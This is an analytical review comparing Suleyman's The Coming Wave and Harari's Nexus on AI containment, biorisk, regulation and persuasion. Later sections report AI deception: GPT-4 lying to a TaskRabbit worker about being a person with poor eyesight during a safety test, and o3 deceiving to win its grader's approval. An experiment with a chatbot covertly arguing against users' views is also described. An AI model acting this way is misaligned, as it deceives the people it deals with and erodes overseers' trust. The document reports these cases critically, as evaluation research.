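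### Why technologies spread

Suleyman starts with the historical claim that almost every foundational technology "gets cheaper and easier to use" and eventually spreads everywhere. He calls the worldwide spread of a new generation of technology a wave. Each wave forms around a general-purpose technology, one like electricity that people can put to almost any use. Captain Brad Worley, who reviewed the book for the US Air Force's Air University, reports that Suleyman counts twenty-four of these before the present one.

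Suleyman also thinks inventors lose control of their inventions as soon as other people have them. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (Rowe, 2025) reprints some of his examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts for posterity and to help the blind, and he was horrified when most people just wanted to play music on it. Early enthusiasts for the motor car thought it would help the environment by ridding the streets of horse dung.

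Containment would mean keeping control of a technology despite all this. P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment* summarises the attempts Suleyman found. People tried to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan and the Qianlong emperor of China tried to keep out foreign technology in general. None of these attempts succeeded in the long run.

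But some attempts to contain a technology succeeded for a long time. Worley mentions the Ottoman Empire's attempt to stop printing in Arabic script. Historians disagree about whether the sultans ever formally banned it, but the first Ottoman press to print Turkish books opened in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. The shoguns kept most foreigners out of Japan for more than two hundred years. Few people would call it a failure if governments could hold back engineered viruses for that long.

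In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs wrote that professional historians would find the wave picture simplistic. They didn't say why, but one weakness is that Suleyman defines a wave as something that spreads round the world, so every wave spreads by definition. A fair test would also count the powerful inventions that people gave up or never widely adopted. Supersonic airliners, for example, began carrying passengers in 1976 but stopped in 2003, largely because they cost so much to run.

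Suleyman accepts that containment is sometimes possible. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an excerpt from the book, gives nine questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain. Governments could ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed. Chemical weapons give a country few advantages, so they are easier to refuse. Nuclear weapons have only one purpose, and fighter jets have never fallen in price the way transistors have. These cases suggest a narrower rule than the one he starts with. People can contain a technology if it stays expensive, does one thing, offers little advantage or has a good substitute. His main argument is that AI and synthetic biology meet none of these conditions.

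### Why this wave is harder to stop

Suleyman names four features that make the new technologies hard to contain. One is asymmetry, which means that a few people can do enormous harm and that attacking is much easier than defending. A swarm of cheap drones can threaten a conventional army, and a single engineered virus could start a pandemic.

Suleyman uses the term "hyper-evolution" for very fast improvement. A company can change a program, run it and send it to every customer the same day, whereas improving a jet engine means building and testing a new one. He expects AI to bring some of this speed to drugs and new materials as more of the design work moves onto computers. A review from the US National Defense University (NDU Press, 2025) emphasised that falling costs drive this innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do.

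Omni-use means that one technology serves many purposes. A government can't ban a general AI model to prevent its dangerous uses without also taking it away from doctors and engineers. Autonomy means that a system can act without a person overseeing each step. Suleyman writes that the more a technology needs people to operate it, the less chance there is of losing control of it.

These features describe AI better than they describe biology. Even if a computer designs a virus quickly, somebody still has to make it in a laboratory and wait for cells to grow. Worley complained that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology, which matters because the worst disaster in the book is biological.

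In the opening chapter, Suleyman also names three incentives that keep development going: competition between countries, enormous profits and a research culture in which scientists publish their work openly. The blogger Peter McCluskey listed competition for prestige instead of open research in his review. Competition between countries seems the hardest to remove. Suleyman says that China regulates civilian AI more strictly than the West, while defence insiders in the West tell him that its military faces no meaningful limits. Every government wants both to restrain the technology and to lead in it, and he writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions".

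### The dilemma

Suleyman thinks that letting the technology spread and trying to contain it could both end badly. If it spreads freely, people will eventually use it for cyberattacks, automated wars and engineered pandemics. If governments try to prevent this, they will have to know what everyone with a computer or a laboratory is doing, and he fears this would lead to a global surveillance state. He doesn't think countries can simply stop developing the technology either, because they need it to deal with climate change and ageing populations, and he argues that societies which stop developing new technology tend to collapse. He sees only a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia.

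The democratic nation-state is supposed to keep people on that path, but Suleyman expects it to weaken whether the technology spreads or the state controls it. Under what he calls the grand bargain, citizens give the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return. If the technology spreads, misinformation, job losses and new kinds of violence will make it harder for the state to keep its side. If the state controls the technology by watching everyone, it may survive but will no longer be democratic. Large companies could also take over much of its power.

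McCluskey was not convinced by one part of this argument, that lost jobs would ruin public finances. Many governments coped with sudden job losses at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, at least for a year. He also expected AI companies to create plenty of wealth for governments to tax. This is reasonable for the United States, but a country with no AI companies would lose the wages without gaining the new tax revenue.

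Suleyman admits that each of these disasters may be unlikely, yet he also says that the technology will lead to catastrophe or dystopia "sooner or later". Shapiro complained that the costly proposals rest on what Suleyman concedes are small risks. Suleyman's two claims can both be true, because small risks add up as more people acquire the means. In an invented example, 1,000 people could make a dangerous virus, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in any given year. The chance that at least one of them tries within twenty years is about 2 per cent. If 100,000 people could do it, the chance is about 86 per cent. This is why Suleyman cares so much about how far a technology spreads. It also means that imperfect containment can still be worth having, although he asks for "watertight answers".

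Suleyman uses the term "pessimism aversion" for the tendency, particularly among elites, to ignore or play down stories that seem too negative. He once showed a room of technology founders and chief executives a picture of the townspeople in The Simpsons carrying clubs and torches, told them "the pitchforks are coming", and got blank stares. At a university seminar shortly before the pandemic, a professor explained that machines for making DNA now cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and fit on a bench in a garage, and that one person probably had the capacity to kill a billion people. Everyone, including Suleyman, went out for pizza afterward, and the audience had already found reasons not to believe the warning.

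Pessimism aversion explains why people might dismiss a true warning, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is true. Audiences have also been right to dismiss many warnings, as Suleyman concedes. The danger is that he can treat any objection as a symptom of pessimism aversion, as he did with regulation. Business Monthly's *Mustafa Suleyman’s The Next Wave Explores How To Contain AI* quotes him calling the hope that good regulation will be enough "the classic pessimism-averse answer". He has better arguments against relying on regulation, for example that it doesn't stop determined criminals or accidents.

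### What a laboratory trial found

The professor claims that an amateur could make a dangerous pathogen and that it could kill a billion people. Suleyman makes the second claim himself. According to Shapiro, he imagines a virus that is less transmissible than chickenpox and kills half the people who catch it, and says that it could cause more than a billion deaths in months. That would take two billion infections, a quarter of the world's population. Starting from one case, infections would have to double about thirty-one times, which would take three months if they doubled every three days and seven months if they doubled every week. So his arithmetic works if nobody slows the spread. Covid-19 took more than a year to infect that many people, and people would probably take far more drastic precautions against a disease that killed half its victims.

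Hong and colleagues (February 2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the first part with a randomised trial in a real laboratory. They gave 153 novices tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people who could use mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

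This is evidence against the idea that AI had already made amateurs dangerous. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with AI had finished instead of four, the difference from the other group would not have been statistically significant. The novices with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The trial used models that are now more than a year old, and it left out trained biologists, whom the professor also had in mind. It does show that laboratory work takes practical skill that people can't get just by reading good instructions, and Suleyman gives this too little weight.

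The companies have become more cautious. In July 2025 OpenAI began applying its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make known biological weapons. Anthropic has one risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed, but he doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand. These precautions show that the developers now take Suleyman's worry seriously, though they don't prove that anyone could use the models to build a weapon.

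### How far AI has spread

Open-weight models are the best evidence for Suleyman's claim about the spread of technology. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw them. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and only months behind the best models American companies sell. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed American model one year will probably be available for anyone to download the next.

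Suleyman expected this and did not like it. He wrote that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path" and that preventing it would mean "real censorship", possibly beyond national borders. Shapiro said he didn't know exactly what this meant, but he didn't like the sound of it. His unease is fair, because Suleyman never says who would do the censoring or what they would censor.

Suleyman also made predictions with dates, which McCluskey advised readers to take more seriously than the vague ones. In 2023, Suleyman wrote that AI looked set to reach human level "across a very wide range of tasks" within three years. That was roughly right, although professionals still beat the best models on most of the Remote Labor Index.

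Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Suleyman proposed what he called a modern Turing test, which would judge a machine by what it could do. In the version that McCluskey quotes, he proposed giving a machine $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on Amazon within a few months. The machine would have to research the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price and sell the goods. He expected a machine to manage this with a few minor human interventions within a year, and probably on its own within three to five years. He was more cautious in the conversation with Harari that The Economist filmed the same month, saying that in five years a machine would quite likely do most but not all of the task.

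No one seems to have published a run of the full test, so his one-year forecast apparently failed, and the three-to-five-year one runs until 2028. The nearest public experiment is much smaller. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month, an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. It started with about $1,000 and lost more than a fifth of it, partly by selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. In a second phase, newer models mostly stopped losing money. But turning $100,000 into $1 million in three months would require more than doubling the money every month, which very few human traders could do. Suleyman also didn't specify whether he meant sales or profit, and a million dollars in sales is far easier.

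### Ten steps towards containment

Suleyman ends the book with ten steps, which begin with the people who write the code and work outwards to treaties and the general public.

| Step | What Suleyman proposes |
|---|---|
| Technical safety | Far more research on safety, on the scale of the Apollo programme, including a reliable off switch |
| Audits | Independent checks, and attacks on systems by testers looking for weaknesses |
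| Choke points | Control of scarce supplies such as advanced chips, to slow development |
| Makers | Critics should help to build the technology |
| Businesses | Companies whose structure ties profit to a social purpose |
| Governments | States that build technology themselves, license it and tax automation |
| Alliances | Treaties on the model of those for nuclear weapons |
| Culture | Developers who share their failures openly, as airlines do after crashes |
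| Movements | Public pressure on everyone else |
| Coherence | All the other steps working together |

Three of the steps matter most. Choke points provide time, safety research is the main use for that time, and alliances keep one country from racing ahead while another is careful. The other steps alone could improve how companies behave but fail to contain the technology.

Choke points are the most practical of the three, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the latest American attempt to use one. Chinese companies had got round limits on importing chips by renting computing power in other countries. Since 19 November, data centres that supply them with a significant amount of computing power need a licence for their advanced chips. The Business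 Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

This supports Suleyman's claim that choke points can only slow the wave for a while and in some areas. The rule can't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own chips, so the choke point may weaken the more the United States uses it.

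Mitcham and Fuchs objected to the Apollo programme for safety. They cited the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not lift people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem, but everyone could agree on when it was solved, whereas people don't agree on what safe AI would be. McCluskey thought a single large project might suit research where people nearly agree on the goal, such as understanding how models work inside. But researchers don't agree on how to give an AI its goals, so he worried that one big project could crowd out the idea that turns out to be right. Both are good objections to a single central programme, but they are weaker against Suleyman's plainer request for more money, which could pay for many competing projects.

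Shapiro asked why a company would spend 20 per cent of its research budget on safety, as Suleyman wants, when its rivals are rushing out products. A law could make them all do it, but the laws that American states have passed since don't go that far. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois has gone furthest. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier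 AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

These laws came within about three years of the book and put part of Suleyman's second and sixth steps into practice. But they mostly require companies to disclose what they do. His definition of containment also includes the ability to limit a technology and even close it down, and requiring companies to publish a safety plan doesn't give a government that ability.

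Suleyman's proposal for alliances looks weakest. Shapiro noted that he calls for a treaty without saying how anyone would enforce it. Mitcham and Fuchs asked whether any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere. They also objected to the book's constant use of "we", which can mean the authors, AI researchers, the West or all of humanity. Suleyman concedes that there is no functional "we" and proposes to build one through popular movements. That is honest, but it makes the hardest part of the problem just one of his ten steps. Mitcham and Fuchs wondered whether he, too, was guilty of pessimism aversion.

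Shapiro thought ordinary law and public disgust would do more than Suleyman expects. In 2018 a Chinese scientist revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent him to prison for three years, scientists around the world condemned him, and Shapiro knew of no similar case since. But judged by Suleyman's questions, this technology was easy to refuse, because it promised little profit and no strategic advantage. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether governments would refuse a technology that promised large profits and a strategic advantage.

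Shapiro also said that Suleyman ignored AI's "winters", periods when progress stalled and funding ran out. Another winter was a real possibility in 2023, but progress has sped up since, so Suleyman has been right on this point so far. Shapiro's cleverest objection was that if AI can solve climate change, as Suleyman hopes, it should be able to solve containment as well, so readers could wait a few years and ask ChatGPT. But containment fails because rivals don't trust one another. Even if a chatbot gave governments a superb plan, they would have to trust both the chatbot and one another enough to follow it.

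McCluskey's main complaint was that the book is vague about what failure would look like. Suleyman warns of an "existential threat to nation-states" and, much later, of a risk to the whole species, but the book's tone is calmer than either warning. McCluskey could only guess what containment meant from the advice on how to achieve it. Suleyman does define the word, but he never says how much control would be enough, so nobody could tell whether a given set of laws had achieved containment. McCluskey also noticed that Suleyman gives a single sentence to avoiding self-improving machines, which may be the most important rule in the book. McCluskey still gave the book four stars for seriously trying to tell ordinary readers that big changes were coming.

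Reviewers disagreed about the ten steps. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* called them "generally sensible". Worley thought most of them were grandiose and largely unattainable, while McCluskey thought they were too ordinary for the size of the problem. All three views have some truth. Audits and safety research are sensible and under way. A worldwide treaty would match the danger, but nobody knows how to get one. The sceptics were more concerned about climate change. Shapiro called carbon the thing to contain, and Andrew Gregory, in the Raspberry Pi magazine, found the book "passionate and articulate, and ultimately unconvincing" and expected climate change to wipe people out first.

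### The argument with Harari

A week after the book came out, Suleyman discussed it with Yuval Noah Harari in London. The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023) has the full conversation, filmed on 11 September. They agreed that the technology could bring enormous benefits and that people could still choose how to develop it. Harari thought the choice might remain open for another five, ten or thirty years.

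Suleyman and Harari disagreed about what kind of thing AI is. When Suleyman described a machine that could carry out a business plan by itself, Harari said this was the end of human-dominated history. He argued that no earlier invention could make decisions, and that even the atom bomb did not choose Hiroshima. Suleyman answered that AI systems "are not autonomous tools by default", that engineers choose which abilities and limits to build in, and that we shouldn't imagine the systems have intentions. This is in tension with his book, which lists growing autonomy among the reasons why AI is hard to contain. He could say that autonomy is dangerous because companies will choose to build it. But engineers don't fully choose what a model learns, as the o3 model's pursuit of its grader's approval suggests, so Harari was closer to the truth on this point.

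They also differed about whether the bargain was a good one. Suleyman said that almost everything of value around us is a product of intelligence, so having far more of it should make people much better off. Harari called intelligence overrated, since the cleverest species is also the most destructive, and he worried that the bargain would not be worth it.

Suleyman and Harari disagreed less about jobs. Suleyman expected no significant threat to them for ten to twenty years, and Harari agreed that a world without work was unlikely within decades. But Harari worried about the transition. He said that three years of 25 per cent unemployment had helped bring Hitler to power, and that new jobs in California would not help textile workers in Guatemala or Pakistan. By February 2026 Suleyman expected disruption much sooner, telling the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most of the tasks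 of lawyers, accountants and other office workers within 12 to 18 months. Automating tasks doesn't always destroy jobs, but such a rapid change would be much closer to the transition Harari feared.

### A warning from someone who sells the technology

When the book came out, Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a chatbot company. Shapiro noted drily that Suleyman did not support a moratorium and had just started a new AI company. The Economist's interviewer told viewers that Suleyman was a fellow director on the magazine's board and was always pushing everyone there to go faster.

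Besides his interest in making AI sound powerful, Suleyman had other interests that could have shaped the book. Licences and limits on openness would burden small companies and competitors that offer free products more than Microsoft, although he was not at Microsoft when he proposed them. His fourth step, that critics should become makers, also justifies his own career. Mitcham and Fuchs observed that he presents himself as the model for it, and McCluskey thought it relied on controversial assumptions that Suleyman doesn't explain. On the other hand, some of his proposals, such as the 20 per cent for safety and a tax on automation, would cost companies like his a good deal. His interests also don't affect whether his claims about DNA machines and falling prices are true.

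The conflict matters more for what he has done since joining Microsoft. In a November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he announced that Microsoft was working towards what his website calls "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people and humanity". He wrote that these systems would address particular problems such as medical diagnosis and have limited autonomy, and he rejected unlimited superintelligence. In the book he likewise says that governments should encourage specialised systems because general ones are harder to contain. But the frontier models he now builds are general-purpose, and customers increasingly want them to act on their own.

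Suleyman's promise not to build AI that Microsoft can't align is worth having, but Microsoft would judge for itself whether it had kept that promise. The promise also covers only Microsoft's own systems, and his main fear in The Coming Wave was what everyone else would do with theirs.

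## Harari's Nexus and the power of non-human decision makers

Yuval Noah Harari worries that people will stop making the decisions, whereas Mustafa Suleyman worries about what people will do with AI. Harari bases his concern on a theory of information that takes up the first half of *Nexus*. He starts by asking why people, who know far more than their ancestors did, are wrecking the climate and stockpiling weapons that could destroy them. He blames the way people cooperate, not the greed or pride that old stories usually blame. He argues that human power comes from large groups, which hold together by sharing information, much of it false.

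### What information is for

Harari argues against what he calls the naive view of information, which says that enough information leads to truth, and truth leads to both power and wisdom. To show that powerful people have believed it, he quotes Barack Obama telling an audience in Shanghai in 2009 that the more freely information flows, the stronger a society becomes, and Mark Zuckerberg saying that Facebook would promote understanding by helping people to share more.

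Harari admits that the naive view is sometimes right. Only one of the poet Goethe's five children survived infancy, and the other four probably died because their blood was incompatible with their mother's. Doctors learned to treat this condition by collecting and sharing a great deal of data about blood groups, and fewer than 2 per cent of affected babies now die.

Harari thinks that most information doesn't describe the world. Music, for example, describes nothing, and astrology is wrong about the influence of the planets, yet for thousands of years rulers consulted horoscopes before going to war. He counts both as information because they connect people and get them to act together. He uses the term "information network" for the people, documents and now computers that exchange information. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine, he calls the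 ability to cooperate in very large numbers the human superpower.

A network has to get some facts right and also keep its members in order, and these aims often conflict. To build an atom bomb, a state needs physicists who understand atoms, but it also needs thousands of miners, guards and clerks to follow orders, and knowing physics doesn't help it get them to obey. Harari points out that Iran's nuclear scientists take orders from experts in theology. Fiction is useful for keeping order because its authors can make it as simple and flattering as they like, while the truth is often complicated and unwelcome.

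Harari claims that networks built on delusion need not collapse, which is more contentious than saying that a false story can unite a crowd. He points out that the Axis powers came close to winning the Second World War and that Stalin's heirs had a reasonable chance of winning the Cold War. A defender of the naive view could reply that both lost. Two cases can't settle the question, but Harari's warning about AI depends only on the weaker claim that truth has no automatic advantage. That claim is well supported, since astrology has outlived nearly every state whose rulers believed in it.

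He also rejects the opposite view, which he associates with populists, that information is only a weapon. People who say everyone lies for power give their listeners no reason to trust them either.

### Printing presses and witches

Harari compares two early printed books to answer admirers of information technology who credit the printing press with the Scientific Revolution. Nicolaus Copernicus published his case that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, and the first printing of about 400 copies failed to sell out. *The Hammer of the Witches*, by the friar Heinrich Kramer, sold much better. Kramer had tried to start a witch hunt in Innsbruck in 1485, but the local bishop expelled him. He then wrote this handbook on how to find, interrogate and kill witches, and printers kept reissuing it for nearly two centuries. Harari estimates that Europe's witch hunts killed between 40,000 and 50,000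 people.

The comparison is a little unfair to Copernicus. The astronomer Owen Gingerich spent decades tracking down surviving copies of Copernicus's book and found notes by leading astronomers in the margins of many, so a small printing had reached the people who could use it. The press also didn't cause the witch hunts by itself. The worst of the killing came between about 1560 and 1630, a century after Gutenberg, and the Dutch, who had one of the busiest book trades in Europe, stopped executing witches early in the seventeenth century. But the press did spread Kramer's fantasies at least as readily as Copernicus's astronomy, which is enough to refute the naive view.

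Harari thinks modern science came from institutions that reward people for finding mistakes. He calls an institution's built-in way of finding and admitting its own errors a self-correcting mechanism. In 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that chemists thought impossible. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, ridiculed him, but other laboratories checked his finding, and Shechtman won a Nobel prize in 2011. Laws can also have self-correcting mechanisms. The American constitution allowed slavery, but it included a procedure for amendment, which Americans used to abolish slavery. The Ten Commandments also treat slavery as normal, since the tenth forbids coveting a neighbour's slaves, but they include no way of changing them.

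The Catholic Church is Harari's example of an institution with weak self-correction, but a case from the witch hunts complicates this. In 1611 a Spanish inquisitor, Alonso de Salazar Frías, began to check the confessions of supposed witches in the Basque Country. He found no evidence of witchcraft and concluded that there had been no witches there until people began to talk and write about them. The Inquisition, a Catholic court, then all but stopped executing witches, while secular courts elsewhere kept burning them. The Church could correct this error while refusing to admit others, and calling a whole institution strong or weak at self-correction hides such differences.

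Harari applies the same test to governments. In a democracy, information flows through many independent channels, and voters, courts and journalists can expose a government's mistakes. A totalitarian state sends information to one centre that claims to be infallible. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a local radio station reported it within hours. After the explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later.

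This system harms dictators too. When Stalin had a stroke in March 1953, he lay on the floor for hours because his guards were afraid to go in, and several of the country's best doctors were in prison on a charge of plotting to kill Soviet leaders. Democracies have the opposite weakness. The journalists and judges who expose a government's errors also weaken people's trust in it, and a society can collapse when its people trust nothing.

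### How computers join the network

Harari argues that computers differ from earlier information technologies because they can make decisions and create new ideas by themselves. Human printers chose whether to print Copernicus or Kramer, and people decided which tax records to keep on clay tablets and what to say in radio speeches. Harari writes that AI "isn't a tool – it's an agent", and he therefore counts computers as members of the network. The software that chooses what people see on social media already makes such decisions, and his main example is Facebook's part in the violence against Myanmar's Rohingya in 2016 and 2017.

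Once computers are members of an information network, information can travel without any person handling it. Harari imagines one computer posting a false news story it has written. A second computer identifies the story as fake and deletes it, while a third treats it as the start of a crisis and sells shares, which prompts other computers to sell. All this could happen in seconds, before anyone had read the story.

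Harari's best historical parallel is the selection of the New Testament. In 367 Athanasius, the bishop of Alexandria, listed the 27 texts that became the New Testament. His list included the First Letter to Timothy, which tells women to learn in silence, and left out the Acts of Paul and Thecla, in which a woman preaches. Athanasius wrote none of these texts, but his selection shaped what Christians thought about women for sixteen centuries. In the same way, a machine that only selects what others have written could change what people believe.

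Harari focuses most on language because laws, money, contracts and religions consist of words, and he thinks a machine that masters words can gain influence over all of them. Tegmark's Prometheus took over the world by similar means, but Harari's scenario doesn't require superintelligence or a secret plan.

Suleyman objected that engineers decide what a system can do. They often do, but the system still makes decisions. A loan officer follows a policy that someone else wrote, and people still regard her as the one who decides. If a bank replaces her with a program, the program makes those decisions instead, and the managers may be unable to explain why it turned down a particular customer.

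### The dangers Harari expects

Harari first warns of manipulation. Social networks have competed for people's attention, and he expects the next contest to be for their intimacy, because a friend is more likely than an advertisement to change someone's mind. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen. He had told his chatbot girlfriend that he was an assassin, and it had encouraged him. Chail had lost touch with reality by then, so the case shows only that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion someone already has.

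Surveillance is a danger that doesn't depend on persuading anyone. The Romanian secret police once posted an agent beside a computer scientist's desk for years, but watching 20 million people round the clock in eight-hour shifts would have taken 60 million agents. Phones and cameras can now do the watching, and software can analyze what they record. Iran already uses cameras to identify women who drive without a headscarf. Harari adds that people, unlike computers, need rest, so a network that never switches off could wear them down even if nobody meant it to.

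He also fears a bureaucracy that nobody understands. In 2013 a judge in Wisconsin sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a program that rated him likely to reoffend. The company kept its method secret, and the state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. Lawmakers could end that kind of secrecy, but opening up a modern AI system might not help, since even its makers can't fully explain its answers. Harari imagines the same problem in finance. Few people understood the mortgage investments that helped cause the crash of 2008, and AI could invent ones that no human can follow. Elected politicians could then choose only among options that other machines recommended.

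Harari thinks dictators have a particular reason to fear AI. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him, so Sejanus largely ran the empire. In Harari's modern version, an algorithm wakes a dictator at four in the morning, warns that the defence minister is planning a coup, and asks for permission to kill the minister. If the dictator agrees, he becomes the algorithm's puppet. If he refuses and the warning was true, he may soon be dead. He can't frighten the algorithm into loyalty as he would an official. He could, however, run several rival systems and compare their warnings, as dictators have often set one secret service to watch another. Harari's scenario is most convincing for a dictator who relies on a single system, which is also the cheapest and most tempting arrangement.

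The last danger is a world divided by what Harari calls the Silicon Curtain, with rival digital empires running on different computers, rules and values. He argues that these empires would take a poor country's data and sell back AI services, much as the old empires shipped cotton out of their colonies and sold back cloth. He cites a PwC forecast that China and North America will receive about 70 per cent of the money AI adds to the world economy by 2030. He also thinks cyberwar is harder to deter than nuclear war, because a government can't tell whether an enemy has already disabled its weapons, and that uncertainty may tempt it to strike first.

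The American limits on chips fit this forecast, but the division is far from complete as long as anyone can download China's open-weight models.

### GPT-4 and the "I am not a robot" test

In a review of *Nexus* for the journal AI & Society, Konch (2025) was struck by Harari's best-known example of a machine manipulating a person. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. At one point GPT-4 couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

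Harari grants that the researchers set the goal, but he stresses that nobody programmed GPT-4 to lie or taught it which lie would work.

OpenAI's short account of the test left out how much help the model had. GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions and reported back. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who doubted Russell's forecast, read the testers' log and found that they had guided the model at several points, including towards TaskRabbit. They had also asked it to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. The model therefore came up with the lie, but the idea of hiring a person came at least partly from the researchers. In the same round of tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at acquiring resources and copying itself without help.

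The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could plan and carry out a deception by itself, but good evidence that a model will lie to finish a task when nobody has told it to. The tests of OpenAI's o3, in which the model called its own plan "explicit deception", support the same point better because the researchers ran them many times and varied one thing at a time. Neither case shows how well machines can change people's minds, and the TaskRabbit worker only believed one plausible excuse from a stranger.

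### How well AI persuades people

Two experiments from 2026 bear on Harari's fear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI model that tried to win them over, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

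| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI models' average. In the fourth study, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

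The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

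These results support Harari's theory of information but weaken his forecast that AI would persuade people through friendship. Claims persuaded people whether or not they were true, much as he would expect. But the AI persuaded them mostly by offering more facts and figures. Slowing it had about twice the effect on people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned as on their sense of being understood, and lowered all three.

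The effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. By then, the AI's effect in this group had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. The extra donations had also disappeared.

The second experiment comes closer to what Harari feared. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage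 point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

The difference is probably due to exposure. Most people rarely ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the secret persuader had to wait for them to mention it, while the open persuader had their full attention. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make anyone sit through a debate.

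One point can still decide an election. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each, and with them the presidency. A company whose chatbot leaned the same way with hundreds of millions of users could affect an election that close, although changing someone's opinion about a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote. The effect of eight weeks with a general-purpose assistant may also differ from that of years with a chatbot that someone regards as a close friend, which nobody has yet tested.

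Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with the eight-week study. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to these models, yet there is no evidence that the models are persuading people in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve than success in experiments. He distinguishes persuasion, in which people can inspect and reject the reasons they hear, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. By this definition, the AI models in the first experiment were mainly persuading, although some of their claims were false. Harari's warning is about manipulation, so evidence that AI persuades well through open argument supports it only indirectly.

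### Harari's remedies

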